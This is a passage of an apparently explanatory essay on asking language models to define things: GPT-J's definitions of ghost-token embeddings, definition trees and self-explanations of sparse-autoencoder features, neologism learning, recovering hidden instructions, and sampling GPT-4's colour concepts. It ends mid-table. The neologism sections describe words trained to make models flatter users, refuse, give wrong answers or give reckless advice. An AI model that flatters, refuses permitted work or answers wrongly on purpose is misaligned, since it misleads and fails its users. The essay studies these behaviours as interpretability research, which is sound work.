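The angle can't explain why definitions become generic again far out. It changes by less than one degree between 100 and 1,000, yet in that range the model stopped defining "broccoli" as a vegetable. This is probably because each layer adds its result to the list as it was before rescaling. If the numbers in that list are a hundred times larger than usual, these additions barely change it, and later layers can't use the earlier layers' results as they normally would.

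Watkins had also noticed that the tokens lie in a thin shell at a distance of about 2 from the origin, and in another at a distance of about 1 from the centroid. The first post treated the overlap of these shells as a special region that training had created. Readers objected that any single cloud of random points in 4,096 dimensions looks like this. A squared distance is a sum of 4,096 terms, and in such a long sum the large and small terms mostly cancel out, so all the distances are similar. The centroid is 1.718 from the origin, so the distance of 2 follows by Pythagoras, since $\sqrt{1.718^2 + 1^2}$ is 1.99. Watkins accepted the point and added a note to the post.

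The same geometry affects the survey of random points. A random direction from the centroid is nearly perpendicular to almost every word's direction. A random point at distance 1 from the centroid is therefore about 1.4 from a typical token, which is further than the centroid is. Practically none of the points will be close to a word, however many are drawn, so the survey provides very little information about the places where GPT-J stores meanings.

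### The prompt's own default answer

Neither objection explains why the generic answer is about people and groups. One can test what the prompt contributes by leaving out the point. A colleague of Watkins gave the base version of GPT-4 an empty string to define, and at temperature zero it answered "a person who is not a member of the clergy".

Watkins then ran this check on the open models, using a prompt that ended in "would be" instead of "is". GPT-J defined the centroid as "a person who is a member of a group". It defined the empty string as a member of a group whose people share some characteristic or trait, which is very close to its standard answer for points at a distance of 1,000. The new wording also removed the "not" from the centroid's definition.

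The two definitions match less closely in some other models. Pythia 2.8B defined the centroid as "a thing that is not a thing" and the empty string as a person who is not a Latter-day Saint. The small model cosmo-1b, trained mostly on text written by other models, completed the empty-string prompt with "the set of all functions from X to Y". This default apparently came from textbook-like training material.

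Watkins concluded that the empty string rules out any central role for layer normalization, because the prompt contains only ordinary tokens. The check does show that a model can produce the generic answer without an unusual embedding. But the conclusion goes a little too far, since the check doesn't explain why a ghost token near the centroid, or very far from it, should have the same effect as an empty string. Normalization and the sheer length of the vector would explain how the information in the point gets lost, and the prompt's default answer would explain what GPT-J writes once it's gone.

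As a second check, Watkins changed the prompt to "According to the dictionary, 'X' means" and tried it on 50 random points at each of 18 distances. At distance 0.1, the answers no longer mentioned people or groups. About 90% were "'to be' or 'to become'", and the rest paired "to be" with "to exist" or "to have". A version that named the *Oxford English Dictionary* gave "'to be' or 'to have'" 95% of the time. Near the centroid, then, the answer depends almost entirely on the wording of the prompt. The grammar of the prompts probably explains the difference, since "means" often introduces a verb and "a typical definition is" more often introduces a noun.

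From about 1.1 outwards, the new prompts produced much the same range of definitions as the old one, including pieces of cloth, pointed instruments and members of the clergy. Watkins took this as a sign that the pattern doesn't depend much on the prompt. But the code drew new random points for each prompt, so the comparison shows only that the lists of answers are alike, not whether a point defined as "a small round hole" under one prompt would get a similar definition under another.

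The list may also come from the prompts. When prompted for the meaning of the empty string "according to my dictionary", GPT-4's base model produced "to make a hole in something". At temperature 0.33, it also defined the empty string as a small, usually round piece of metal. Both resemble the definitions in the survey of random points, although no ghost token was involved. At most random points, the embedding may have no meaning of its own and only influence which stock definition greedy decoding produces, much as a seed influences the output of a random number generator.

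A prober could test this by comparing how probable a definition $d$ is with and without the point:

$$s(d) = \ln P(d \mid \text{prompt with ghost token}) - \ln P(d \mid \text{prompt with empty string})$$

Suppose a definition about group membership has a probability of 0.02 in both prompts. Its score is zero, even if it is the greedy answer, because the point did not change its probability. If a definition about vegetables rises from 0.000001 to 0.001, its score is 6.9, although greedy decoding might never produce it. The prober would then repeat the measurement with a second prompt to see whether the same definitions score highly for that point.

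Without such a test, the fairest reading is that the definitions on the line through "broccoli" depend mostly on the point, while those at the centroid and beyond 500 depend mostly on the prompt. The strange definitions in between are the hardest to judge. They show what GPT-J writes when it has to define something with almost no information. This is a kind of implicit definition, but of "word in a dictionary" more than of any particular place in the embedding space.

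### Definition trees

A greedy definition includes only the most probable token at each step. In *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* (2024), Watkins used definition trees to show the alternatives too, this time on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. The program runs the prompt "A typical definition of 'X' would be" and takes the five most probable next tokens. It adds each of them to the prompt, takes the five most probable next tokens again, and repeats. Each branch has a cumulative probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens so far. The branch stops when this falls below a cutoff, such as 0.00063.

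In a smaller invented tree, the program might keep two tokens at each step and stop below 0.10:

| Branch | Calculation | Cumulative probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 0.6 | 0.60 | continues |
| "an" | 0.3 | 0.30 | continues |
| "a person" | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.24 | continues |
| "a mental" | 0.6 × 0.35 | 0.21 | continues |
| "an image" | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 | continues |
| "an idea" | 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.09 | stops |
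| "a person who" | 0.24 × 0.9 | 0.216 | continues |
| "a mental image" | 0.21 × 0.6 | 0.126 | continues |
| "a mental picture" | 0.21 × 0.3 | 0.063 | stops |
| "an image in" | 0.15 × 0.8 | 0.120 | continues |

Greedy decoding would follow "a person who" and probably produce another definition about groups. Two other branches of the tree, "a mental image" and "an image in", seem to be about the same thing, and their combined probability of 0.246 is higher than the greedy branch's.

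A hundred random samples at temperature 1 would show this too, but less exactly. About 13 of them, give or take 3, would begin with "a mental image", while the tree gives that phrase's probability as 0.126 with no sampling error. But about six samples would include "a mental picture", which the tree doesn't continue past. The three branches that remain after three tokens hold only 46% of the probability. The rest is in branches that the program cut or never opened, and the tree doesn't show how they would have continued.

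With a cutoff of 0.00063, the losses are much smaller at the start but grow with length. At any depth, no more than 1,587 branches can stay above the cutoff, because their probabilities can't add up to more than one. A branch whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 lasts 33 tokens, and one whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 lasts only ten. A definition that could be worded in many ways may therefore disappear from the tree while a stock phrase keeps growing. The limit of five tokens loses more where the model's probability is spread over many tokens, as it may well be for a ghost token.

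Trees are useful for someone who wants an overview of the likely openings and can see token probabilities. Random samples are still better for estimating the share of each meaning.

### Asking for the meaning of an internal feature

Watkins built the trees to define something more useful than random points. As text passes through a language model, each layer produces a new list of numbers for every token. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary of features. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the original list, the autoencoder computes

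$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in $\mathbf{z}$ gives the strength of one feature. Training makes $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ as close as possible to $\mathbf{h}$ while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Each feature's column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the model's space, and the autoencoder adds up these directions to rebuild the list.

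Many features correspond to something a person can recognise. Google DeepMind (2024) describes one that responds to idioms, such as "nail" in "hit the nail on the head". The autoencoder doesn't name the features, so researchers usually name each one by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and having a language model summarise what those texts have in common. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that how well sparse autoencoders work is under debate.

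Watkins tried to get the name from the feature's direction instead. The program scales the direction to a length of 3.8 and adds it to the centroid. In Gemma-2B, 3.8 is the typical distance of a token from the centroid, so the result lies about where a real word might. The program then overwrites a little-used token with this result and grows a definition tree. A direction from the twelfth layer might mean the same thing at the input, since each layer adds to the same running list, but this is not guaranteed.

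The definition tree for feature 121 at layer 12 apparently matches the texts that activate the feature, which are about mental images and insights. Watkins counted it as a striking success. Feature 17 at layer 6 responds to short statements and brief remarks. Its tree was only partly relevant, and neither different settings nor the autoencoder's other set of weights improved it. A commenter judged the tree more favorably, noting that its top branches were about short stories and speeches. The other branches were generic phrases like "a group of people who are", similar to those in the survey of GPT-J. The commenter suggested filtering these out, and Watkins proposed finding the most common outputs by growing trees for a huge number of random points.

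Watkins acknowledged a problem with both examples. Some features need a greater length than others to give a relevant tree, and nobody knows in advance which ones. A prober who has already seen the activating texts can adjust the settings until the expected answer appears, but a prober studying an unfamiliar feature can't know when to stop.

Dmitrii Kharlapenko and colleagues had met the same difficulty a few months earlier, in *Self-explaining SAE features* (2024). They asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X", wrote the start of its answer, and put a feature's direction in place of "X" at the second layer. The explanations contradicted each other when the direction was too short and became generic when it was too long. The researchers chose a length automatically by combining measurements of how strongly the feature still showed up in a later layer and how uncertain the model was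 about the first token of its answer.

They then checked by hand 100 features where a judging model had found that these self-explanations disagreed with the published labels. Under a lenient standard, only the self-explanation was right for 33 features and only the label for 9. Under a strict standard, the counts were 20 and 21. The labels were a weak baseline, because GPT-3.5 had written each one from just a few examples.

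Definitions describe what words mean, so they can miss a feature that responds to spelling. For a feature that responds to words starting with "Char", the model produced definitions about gifts, apparently from "charity", and about something charming. A prompt that asked the model to repeat "X" four times worked better.

### Teaching a model to describe its features

A fluent definition of a feature can be completely wrong. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) shows a Llama model's answers for a feature that responds to event-handling code. At one length the model described "a small hill or mound of earth", and at another a formal meeting. Both answers resemble GPT-J's definitions of random points.

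Unlike a random point's definition, a feature's definition can be tested. Pepper and colleagues had a model write texts to match each definition and then measured what percentage activated the feature. The hill definition scored 0%, and the feature's published label scored 2%. The label's only content was that the assistant should complete a code snippet, and 50 other features had the same label.

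Different features often share an explanation, so an explanation can be true of a feature without distinguishing it from its neighbours. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calculated that the average explanation supplies only 70% of the information needed to identify its feature.

To improve the answers, Pepper and colleagues trained a small adapter on pairs of directions and labels and left the language model itself unchanged. In its simplest form, the adapter multiplies the direction $\mathbf{h}$ by a number and adds a fixed list of numbers:

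$$f(\mathbf{h}) = \alpha\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$$

For the event-handling feature, a slightly larger adapter produced definitions that scored 98% to 100%. The researchers picked this example because it was extreme. Across the features they tested in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the average score was 70%, compared with 48% for the untrained method and 50% for the published labels.

The fixed list $\mathbf{b}$, which is the same for every feature, accounted for about 85% of the improvement in training. Pepper and colleagues describe it as a default prior for interpretations, because it leads the model to write a generic feature label when no feature is present. The original prompt also set a default, which led the model towards dictionary entries about hills and meetings. Because the adapter already leads the model towards text typical of feature labels, the feature's direction has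 to supply only the content.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead retrained part of the language model (Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters). Before training, the model's explanations agreed with the published ones for 1% to 3% of features, depending on the test set. The range was 36% to 74% after training on 1,500 examples, and 52% to 81% after 48,000. The published explanations are guesses based on texts that activate the features, so an explanation can agree with them and still be wrong.

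A retrained model might memorise labels and reuse them for similar features. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested for this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. Copying the label of the most similar feature in the training set scored 58.5 out of 100 for similarity to the published label. The trained model scored 76.2, and the untrained one scored 40.1, even with the best of five lengths. Qwen3-8B, from another model family, scored 70.3 after being trained to explain the same Llama features. The gap between the two trained models suggests that a model has an advantage in describing itself, though a modest one on this measure.

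Training also creates the risk that the model writing the description will fill in information it already has. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, had a trained Llama model answer factual questions from another copy's internal numbers. It was right 64% of the time, as was a copy that received only the original text.

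## Asking a model what an invented word means

When GPT-J defined a ghost token, nobody could tell whether the definition was right, because the token had no meaning. Neologism learning avoids this problem by giving a new word a meaning first. Researchers add a word to a model's vocabulary, train it on examples of some behaviour, such as flattering the user, and then ask the model what the word means. They know how the word changes the model's answers, so they can compare the definition with that effect.

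The idea comes from Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which argues that people and language models divide up the world differently, so people will need new words for models' concepts. One of the researchers' first words stood for whatever Google's Gemma rated highly among its own answers. When they used the word to ask for an "extremely good" answer, Gemma rated the results 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for an "extremely not good" answer. Training had never paired the word with "not", so Gemma was treating it a little like an ordinary adjective.

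### Training a single word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added the step of asking for a definition, which they call self-verbalization. They worked with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small post-trained model. Their method has four steps:

1. Add a new word to the vocabulary and give it the embedding of an existing, unrelated word as a starting point.
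2. Freeze everything else in the model.
3. Take ordinary questions and add "Give me a ~word answer" to each. Pair every question with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't.
4. Adjust the new embedding until the answers that show the behaviour become more probable.

Gemma can't infer a new word's meaning from the name the researchers gave it, such as "~singlesentence", because Gemma receives only the word's embedding, not its letters. Gemma also can't write the new word.

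Let $r(y)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer $y$. For each question, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y^+) - r(y^-)]\big) - \ln \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y^+)\big)$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour, $y^-$ is the ordinary answer, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The first term rewards a wider gap between the two answers. On its own, it would allow the probability of both answers to fall, as long as the ordinary answer's fell more. The second term prevents this by rewarding a rise in the probability of $y^+$.

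Hewitt and colleagues trained a separate word for each of seven behaviours. They used 700 questions from LIMA, a collection of varied requests, with three answers to each, and kept another 100 questions for testing. A stronger model wrote the example answers, following instructions such as "Be as verbose as possible." Each new word started with the embedding of an existing one, "accurate" for the first three behaviours in the table and "single" for the other four.

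| Behaviour | Measure | Gemma's usual answers | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | words | 778 | 1,512 |
| Short answers | words | 787 | 90 |
| One-sentence answers | sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 |
| Frequent use of "like" | share of all words | 0.3% | 9.0% |
| Flattery | rating from 1 to 10 | 1.6 | 8.5 |
| Refusal to answer | rating from 1 to 10 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Wrong answers | rating from 1 to 10 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

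### The plug-in test

The researchers asked Gemma about each word in two ways. To get synonyms, they requested a list and wrote the opening words of the reply, so that Gemma had to continue with the list. To get a longer definition, they used twelve prompts, which asked for synonyms, a description of answers that fit the word, the tone Gemma would use, and an instruction that would cause the same behaviour as the word. A larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, then condensed Gemma's replies into a single instruction.

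Any of this could be fluent invention. The plug-in test checks it by replacing the new word in the prompt with the definition and measuring whether the behaviour stays the same. If $b$ is the score of Gemma's usual answers, $t$ the score of the training examples and $x$ the score with the definition plugged in, the share of the gap that the definition closes is

$$\frac{x-b}{t-b}$$

For example, Gemma gave "statement" as a synonym for the invented word for one-sentence answers. Asking for "a statement answer" cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 7.0. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so the synonym closed 86% of the gap.

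| Behaviour | New word | Long definition | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | "detailed", −1% | "voluminous", 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | "exact", 36% | "identical", 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | "statement", 86% | "statement", 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | "solitary", 2% | "single", 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | "unmatched", 17% | "unparalleled", 33% |
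| Refusal to answer | 95% | 76% | "ineffective", 23% | "nonfunctional", 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | "small", 13% | "tiny", 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The long definitions did nearly as well as the words themselves. The first synonyms did much worse, and their average depends heavily on "statement". The other six average 15%.

Gemma defined the word for using "like" incorrectly, even though the word's embedding made Gemma use "like" often. Gemma's synonyms for the word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". When asked to describe the answers, Gemma wrote about focusing on individual elements, in sentences full of "like". Gemini's condensed instruction did mention using "like" as a filler, but Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini got this from the way Gemma's replies were written, not from a description.

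Something similar may have happened with flattery. One of Gemma's replies wrongly described the answers as almost robotic and overly formal, while several others praised the user lavishly. Gemini's instruction was to open with a warm compliment, and it closed the whole gap. The 83% therefore measures how much a capable reader can learn from Gemma's replies, including from the behaviour they show, rather than how accurately Gemma described the words.

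### The case of "lack"

The plug-in test grew out of an early, informal experiment with an invented word for one-sentence answers. The researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Its answer included a pronunciation, a made-up derivation from Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and a list containing "no", "lack", "absence", "void" and six similar words. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, the researchers took "lack" for a negative result because they had hoped for something like "short" or "concise".

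Then they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions. The average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes 65% of the gap. When asked for a "lack" tiramisu recipe, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, and finished with "Repeat." The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Asking Gemma for a single sentence didn't produce the same clipped tone, so in that respect "lack" described the new word better than the researchers' own label did.

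Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they look odd to people but reliably produce the behaviour in a model. Another is "unrivaled", since asking for "an unrivaled answer" closed 25% of the gap to flattery. Conversely, "lengthy" is what a person would choose for the long-answer word, yet it closed only 13% of the gap, and "detailed" had practically no effect. A person grading the definitions by eye would have accepted "lengthy" and rejected "lack".

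Not every odd word shortens Gemma's answers. "Record", another synonym from the main experiment, left the average at 42.8 sentences. The claim that "lack" is "machine-only" is less certain, because nobody tested how people respond to a request for "a lack answer", and some might well guess that it should be brief. Gemma and Gemini also both come from Google, so the effect of "lack" on both doesn't show that it would work on models in general.

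### When the test and the meaning come apart

A definition can pass the plug-in test by producing the right score with the wrong kind of answer. The long definition of the wrong-answer word closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself. It was an instruction for Gemma to reply with a randomly selected word or a string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. Such replies are certainly wrong, so they scored 9.3 out of 10. The training examples, which came from an instruction to give factually wrong or otherwise flawed answers, scored 7.6. The rating doesn't separate false answers from gibberish, but the difference matters to anyone using the definition to predict what the word does.

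Some of the synonyms may also describe where the embedding started rather than what it learned. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Plugging in "accurate" closed 27% of the gap, although that embedding had received no training. The same may be true of "solitary" and "lone", since the word for using "like" began as a copy of "single".

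A correct definition can also fail the plug-in test. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) tested open models on XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. The models saw three worked examples and had to complete another. Adding the word "XOR" to the prompt raised accuracy well above the level reached with the examples alone, and also above the level reached with the examples and a correct description of the operation. The plug-in test would therefore have made that description look like a poor definition. The researchers suggest that the models had met "XOR" so often in training that the word itself had come to encode the procedure. For the rarer word "XNOR", neither the name nor the description helped.

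The test shows whether a definition has much the same effect as the word on the chosen measure, but not whether the two work through the same processes inside the model.

### Words a model can follow but not define

In later experiments, the quality of these definitions varied a lot between models. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two words on Mistral 7B. A word for answers under 50 words closed 95.5% of the gap, and a word for answers suited to schoolchildren closed 69.2%. The synonyms were sensible: "brief" and "succinct" for the first word, "childlike" and "simple" for the second. Both words had started as copies of "general", but none of these synonyms resembles it in meaning.

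When the researchers asked what the schoolchildren word meant, however, Mistral sometimes produced words that don't exist, such as "Poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy to understand. Unlike Gemma in the earlier experiments, Mistral was free to write the new word. Park and colleagues think these words may have been failed attempts to write it, since Mistral had hardly ever seen it in an answer.

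*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) sampled definitions more systematically. The researchers trained a word on reckless advice about extreme sports in three models of about 30 billion parameters, then collected 90 one-word answers about the word's meaning from each model. As a control, they asked the same questions about an untrained copy of "thing", the word training had started from.

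| Model | Most frequent answers for the trained word | Most frequent answer for the untrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | "imbalance" 24, "slight" 6, "risky" 4, "wrong" 4 | "object" 77 |
| Gemma | "understand" 30, "lied" 19, "succeed" 14 | "object" 90 |
| OLMo | "entity" 20, "object" 16, "thing" 8 | "object" 58 |

Only Qwen's answers had much to do with recklessness. "Risky", "careless" and "negligence" made up 10 of its 90 answers, and someone who asked once would most likely have got "imbalance". OLMo's answers mostly described the starting word. Yet all three models could apply the new word to examples, even though they couldn't put its meaning into words. When the question used the word, they told reckless advice from safe advice with at least 93% accuracy.

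That ability probably depended on the training, in which Africa and Holmes had included questions such as whether a given answer contained the new quality. In a pilot study on two smaller Qwen models, they also trained words only on requests of the form "Give me a ~word answer", as Hewitt and colleagues had done. In 11 of 12 cases, the model then failed a test of recognising and comparing examples. Hewitt and colleagues had found that words trained with a single prompt wording worked less well with others. Across five behaviours, such words closed 101% of the gap with the original wording but an average of 75% over several wordings. Training with many wordings raised that average to 96%. A question about a word's meaning is another unfamiliar wording, so a poor definition may be partly due to narrow training.

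*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which studied models that process both images and text, found that the answers reflected the starting point even more strongly. When asked directly about trained embeddings, the model usually named the token they had started from, a blank space. Asking it to describe the objects in images while the embeddings were active, and then summarising the descriptions, gave a prompt that scored 12.5 on object detection, but the same procedure without the trained embeddings scored 12.2. Hewitt and colleagues didn't report a comparable baseline for their long definitions, which they could have obtained by having Gemini condense only the replies Gemma gave without the new word.

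### Choosing the definition that works best

The plug-in test can select definitions as well as grade them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) did this in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, where they knew the right answer. They told a model to love a certain animal and had it write thousands of number sequences. They then trained 128 embeddings, placed where the model's instructions normally go, to make those numbers as probable as possible, and asked the model to repeat its instructions.

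The model often defaulted to "You are a helpful assistant", much as GPT-J defaulted to group membership. So the researchers built up the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that made the number sequences most probable. Of 20 final texts, 18 named the animal. The model named that animal as its favourite 88% of the time on average when given these texts as instructions, compared with 98% with the original instructions and 4% with none.

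This is a stricter plug-in test than counting words or sentences. If $s^*$ is the original instruction and $s$ a candidate, the average loss on the numbers is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

where $x$ is a request for numbers and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the candidate's probabilities are from the original's. It is zero only if the two match exactly, and Hu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no other instruction gives an exact match. A definition that asked for gibberish would do badly on such a test if the word itself produced coherent false answers.

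The guarantee holds only if there was an instruction to recover. When the researchers made the model love an animal by altering its internal numbers, the method worked much less often. In about a third of those runs, the search found a text that named the animal but selected a different text, apparently because a more generic one fitted the numbers better. The best-scoring text can also contain material unrelated to the behaviour. One text, recovered from data that encouraged agreeing with the user, contained a promise to give only compliments, followed by a warning about being very judgmental about carbs.

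In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to turn such learned embeddings into ordinary descriptions. When used as prompts, the descriptions kept only 32% of the embeddings' performance on average.

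## Recovering the colour a word stands for

Colour codes can show which yellows fit the word "lemon" and whether a greenish one would do, while a written definition may say only that the fruit is yellow. A program can also measure how far apart two codes are, so the researcher doesn't have to sort sentences by meaning. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, collected GPT-4's colours for six words: "chocolate", "lemon", "strawberry", "grass", "eggshell" and "lavender". They questioned the model in four ways and compared the results with colours that people had chosen for the same words.

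Each code had three numbers. Hue is a position on the colour wheel from 0 to 360, with red at 0, green at 120 and blue at 240. Saturation runs from 0 (grey) to 100 (vivid), and lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white). There are about 3.7 million possible codes.

Ripe lemons vary in colour, and people asked for a lemon colour choose different yellows, some much more often than others. This part of the word's meaning is therefore a probability distribution rather than a single colour code. It is written $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of colour $x$ given the word $c$. Even words for invisible things have such a distribution. *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss, 2024) used ratings from 720 people of how strongly 71 colours go with 70 concepts, including "justice" and "speed".

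### Asking for a code, or for yes or no

The most obvious method, asking GPT-4 500 times for the code that best matches "strawberry", recovers the distribution only if GPT-4 gives each code with probability $p(x \mid c)$. Language models are bad at producing numbers at prescribed rates. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick numbers at random. Qwen3 always picked 42 from the range 1 to 100 when it did not reason first. A post-trained OLMo model asked for a digit gave 3 a probability of 69%, while its base model gave no digit more than 14%.

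In Zhu and colleagues' next method, a program picks colour codes at random from the whole colour space. It asks GPT-4 whether each colour matches an object, such as a strawberry, and keeps the code if the answer is yes. Most of the questions are wasted. If GPT-4 accepts one code in fifty as the colour of a lemon, 500 questions produce about ten lemon colours. The method also gives equal weight to a perfect lemon yellow and a barely tolerable one if GPT-4 always accepts both.

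### A chain of choices

Markov chain Monte Carlo is a way to sample from a distribution that nobody can write down in full. A program moves from one possibility to another, and each move depends only on where it is now. Normally a formula decides whether to accept a move. Psychologists had already put a person in the formula's place, and Zhu and colleagues put GPT-4 there:

1. Start with a random colour.
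2. Propose another colour. In 90% of steps it is close to the current one, and in the rest it can be anywhere in the colour space.
3. Ask GPT-4 which of the two better matches the word, with the options in random order.
4. Record the chosen colour, make it the current one, and return to step 2.

The recorded colours are samples from $p(x \mid c)$ if GPT-4 chooses the proposed colour $x'$ over the current colour $x$ with probability

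$$A(x' \mid x, c) = \frac{p(x' \mid c)}{p(x' \mid c) + p(x \mid c)}$$

This is the Barker acceptance rule, from a 1965 paper on the physics of plasmas. It requires the model to choose each colour in proportion to that colour's probability, so the model must sometimes choose the less probable one.

Suppose there are only three colours, and the true probabilities for "lemon" are 0.6 for yellow, 0.3 for green and 0.1 for blue. The chain is at green and the program proposes yellow. GPT-4 should accept with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or about 67%. If it rejects yellow, the program records green again.

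To see where this leads, imagine 1,000 such chains that all start at blue, the worst colour. At each step, the program proposes one of the other two colours with equal probability. The expected numbers are:

| Step | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 429 | 375 | 196 |
| 2 | 536 | 348 | 116 |
| 3 | 574 | 321 | 105 |
| Many | 600 | 300 | 100 |

The numbers stop changing at 600, 300 and 100 because equal numbers of chains then move in each direction between any two colours. Of the 600 chains at yellow, 300 receive green as the proposal, and a third of these, 100 chains, move to green. Of the 300 at green, 150 receive yellow as the proposal, and two thirds of these, also 100 chains, move to yellow.

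This works for any number of colours. If the program is as likely to propose $x'$ from $x$ as $x$ from $x'$, the traffic from $x$ to $x'$ is proportional to

$$p(x \mid c)\,\frac{p(x' \mid c)}{p(x' \mid c) + p(x \mid c)}$$

Swapping $x$ and $x'$ leaves this expression unchanged, so under the target distribution, moves from $x$ to $x'$ are as frequent as moves back, for every pair. As long as the chain can reach every colour, it converges to the target distribution wherever it starts. Each choice involves only two codes, so there is no need to add up probabilities over 3.7 million.

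GPT-4 answers with a single letter, A or B, so temperature acts on the whole colour at once rather than token by token, as it does in a definition. If the Barker rule holds at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would change the shares of yellow, green and blue from 60%, 30% and 10% to 78%, 20% and 2%. Zhu and colleagues used temperature 1 for all four methods.

The rule is still a strong assumption. If GPT-4 chose yellow over green every time, the chain would reach yellow and stay there, and the spread would disappear. If GPT-4 always answered "A", the chain would accept half of all proposals, because the options are in random order, and would wander evenly over the whole colour space.

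### Filling in one number at a time

Gibbs sampling changes one number of the code at a time and keeps the other two fixed. In one example prompt, GPT-4 receives "strawberry" and the code [270, 50, unknown] and has to supply the lightness. Later steps hide the hue or the saturation, and the cycle repeats. The chain settles on $p(x \mid c)$ if GPT-4 draws each answer from $p(x_k \mid x_{-k}, c)$, where $x_k$ is the hidden number and $x_{-k}$ is the other two. It can move quickly because a single answer can change the hue from blue to red.

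But GPT-4 must again produce numbers at the right rates, and its answers must also be compatible with each other. The hues it gives for a certain lightness may not fit the lightnesses it gives for a certain hue, and then no single distribution matches both. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) points out that such a chain still settles on one distribution, as long as every possible answer always has some chance of being given. That distribution is a compromise between the contradictory answers, and updating the numbers in a different order can change it.

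### Checking that the chains have settled

Zhu and colleagues ran four chains per word, each 500 steps long, for each of the three methods that start from random colours. To check the two kinds of Markov chain, they used a statistic called $\hat R$, which compares chains that started in different places. For long chains it is roughly

$$\hat R \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{V}{W}}$$

where $W$ is the average variance within a chain and $V$ is the variance of the chains' averages. If all chains cover the same colours, their averages nearly coincide and $\hat R$ is close to 1. The usual limit is 1.1, which it reaches when $V$ is 21% of $W$.

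Gibbs sampling typically met this standard within ten steps, while the choice chain was the slowest to settle. One reason may be that its nearby proposals were so close. Zhu and colleagues report a variance of 30 for them, which means typical moves of only 5 or 6 points on a hue scale of 360, compared with about 30 points in the experiment with people.

A low $\hat R$ shows that the chains have similar distributions, but those distributions can all be wrong. A model that always filled in the same three numbers would pass this check almost immediately. Iterated learning, where a model's guess helps to set its next question, can similarly settle on a false prior.

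### How far GPT-4's colours were from people's

The human colours came from *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020). Participants moved a slider that changed one of the numbers that define a colour, until the colour best matched the word. In the version that Zhu and colleagues used, the next step started from the average of several people's settings.

For the comparison, Zhu and colleagues divided the colour space into 1,800 boxes and estimated how much probability people and GPT-4 put in each. They measured the difference with the Hellinger distance $H$:

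$$H^2 = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2 = 1 - \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two probabilities for box $i$. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no box in common. The numbers in brackets are the distances between GPT-4's most probable colour and people's.

| Word | Asking for a code | Yes or no | Choice chain | Gibbs sampling |
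|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 (9.2) | 0.96 (4.6) | 0.85 (4.0) | 0.95 (7.7) |
| Lemon | 1.00 (13.5) | 0.99 (5.0) | 0.95 (3.2) | 1.00 (9.3) |
| Strawberry | 0.80 (5.1) | 0.93 (5.5) | 0.93 (4.7) | 0.93 (9.1) |
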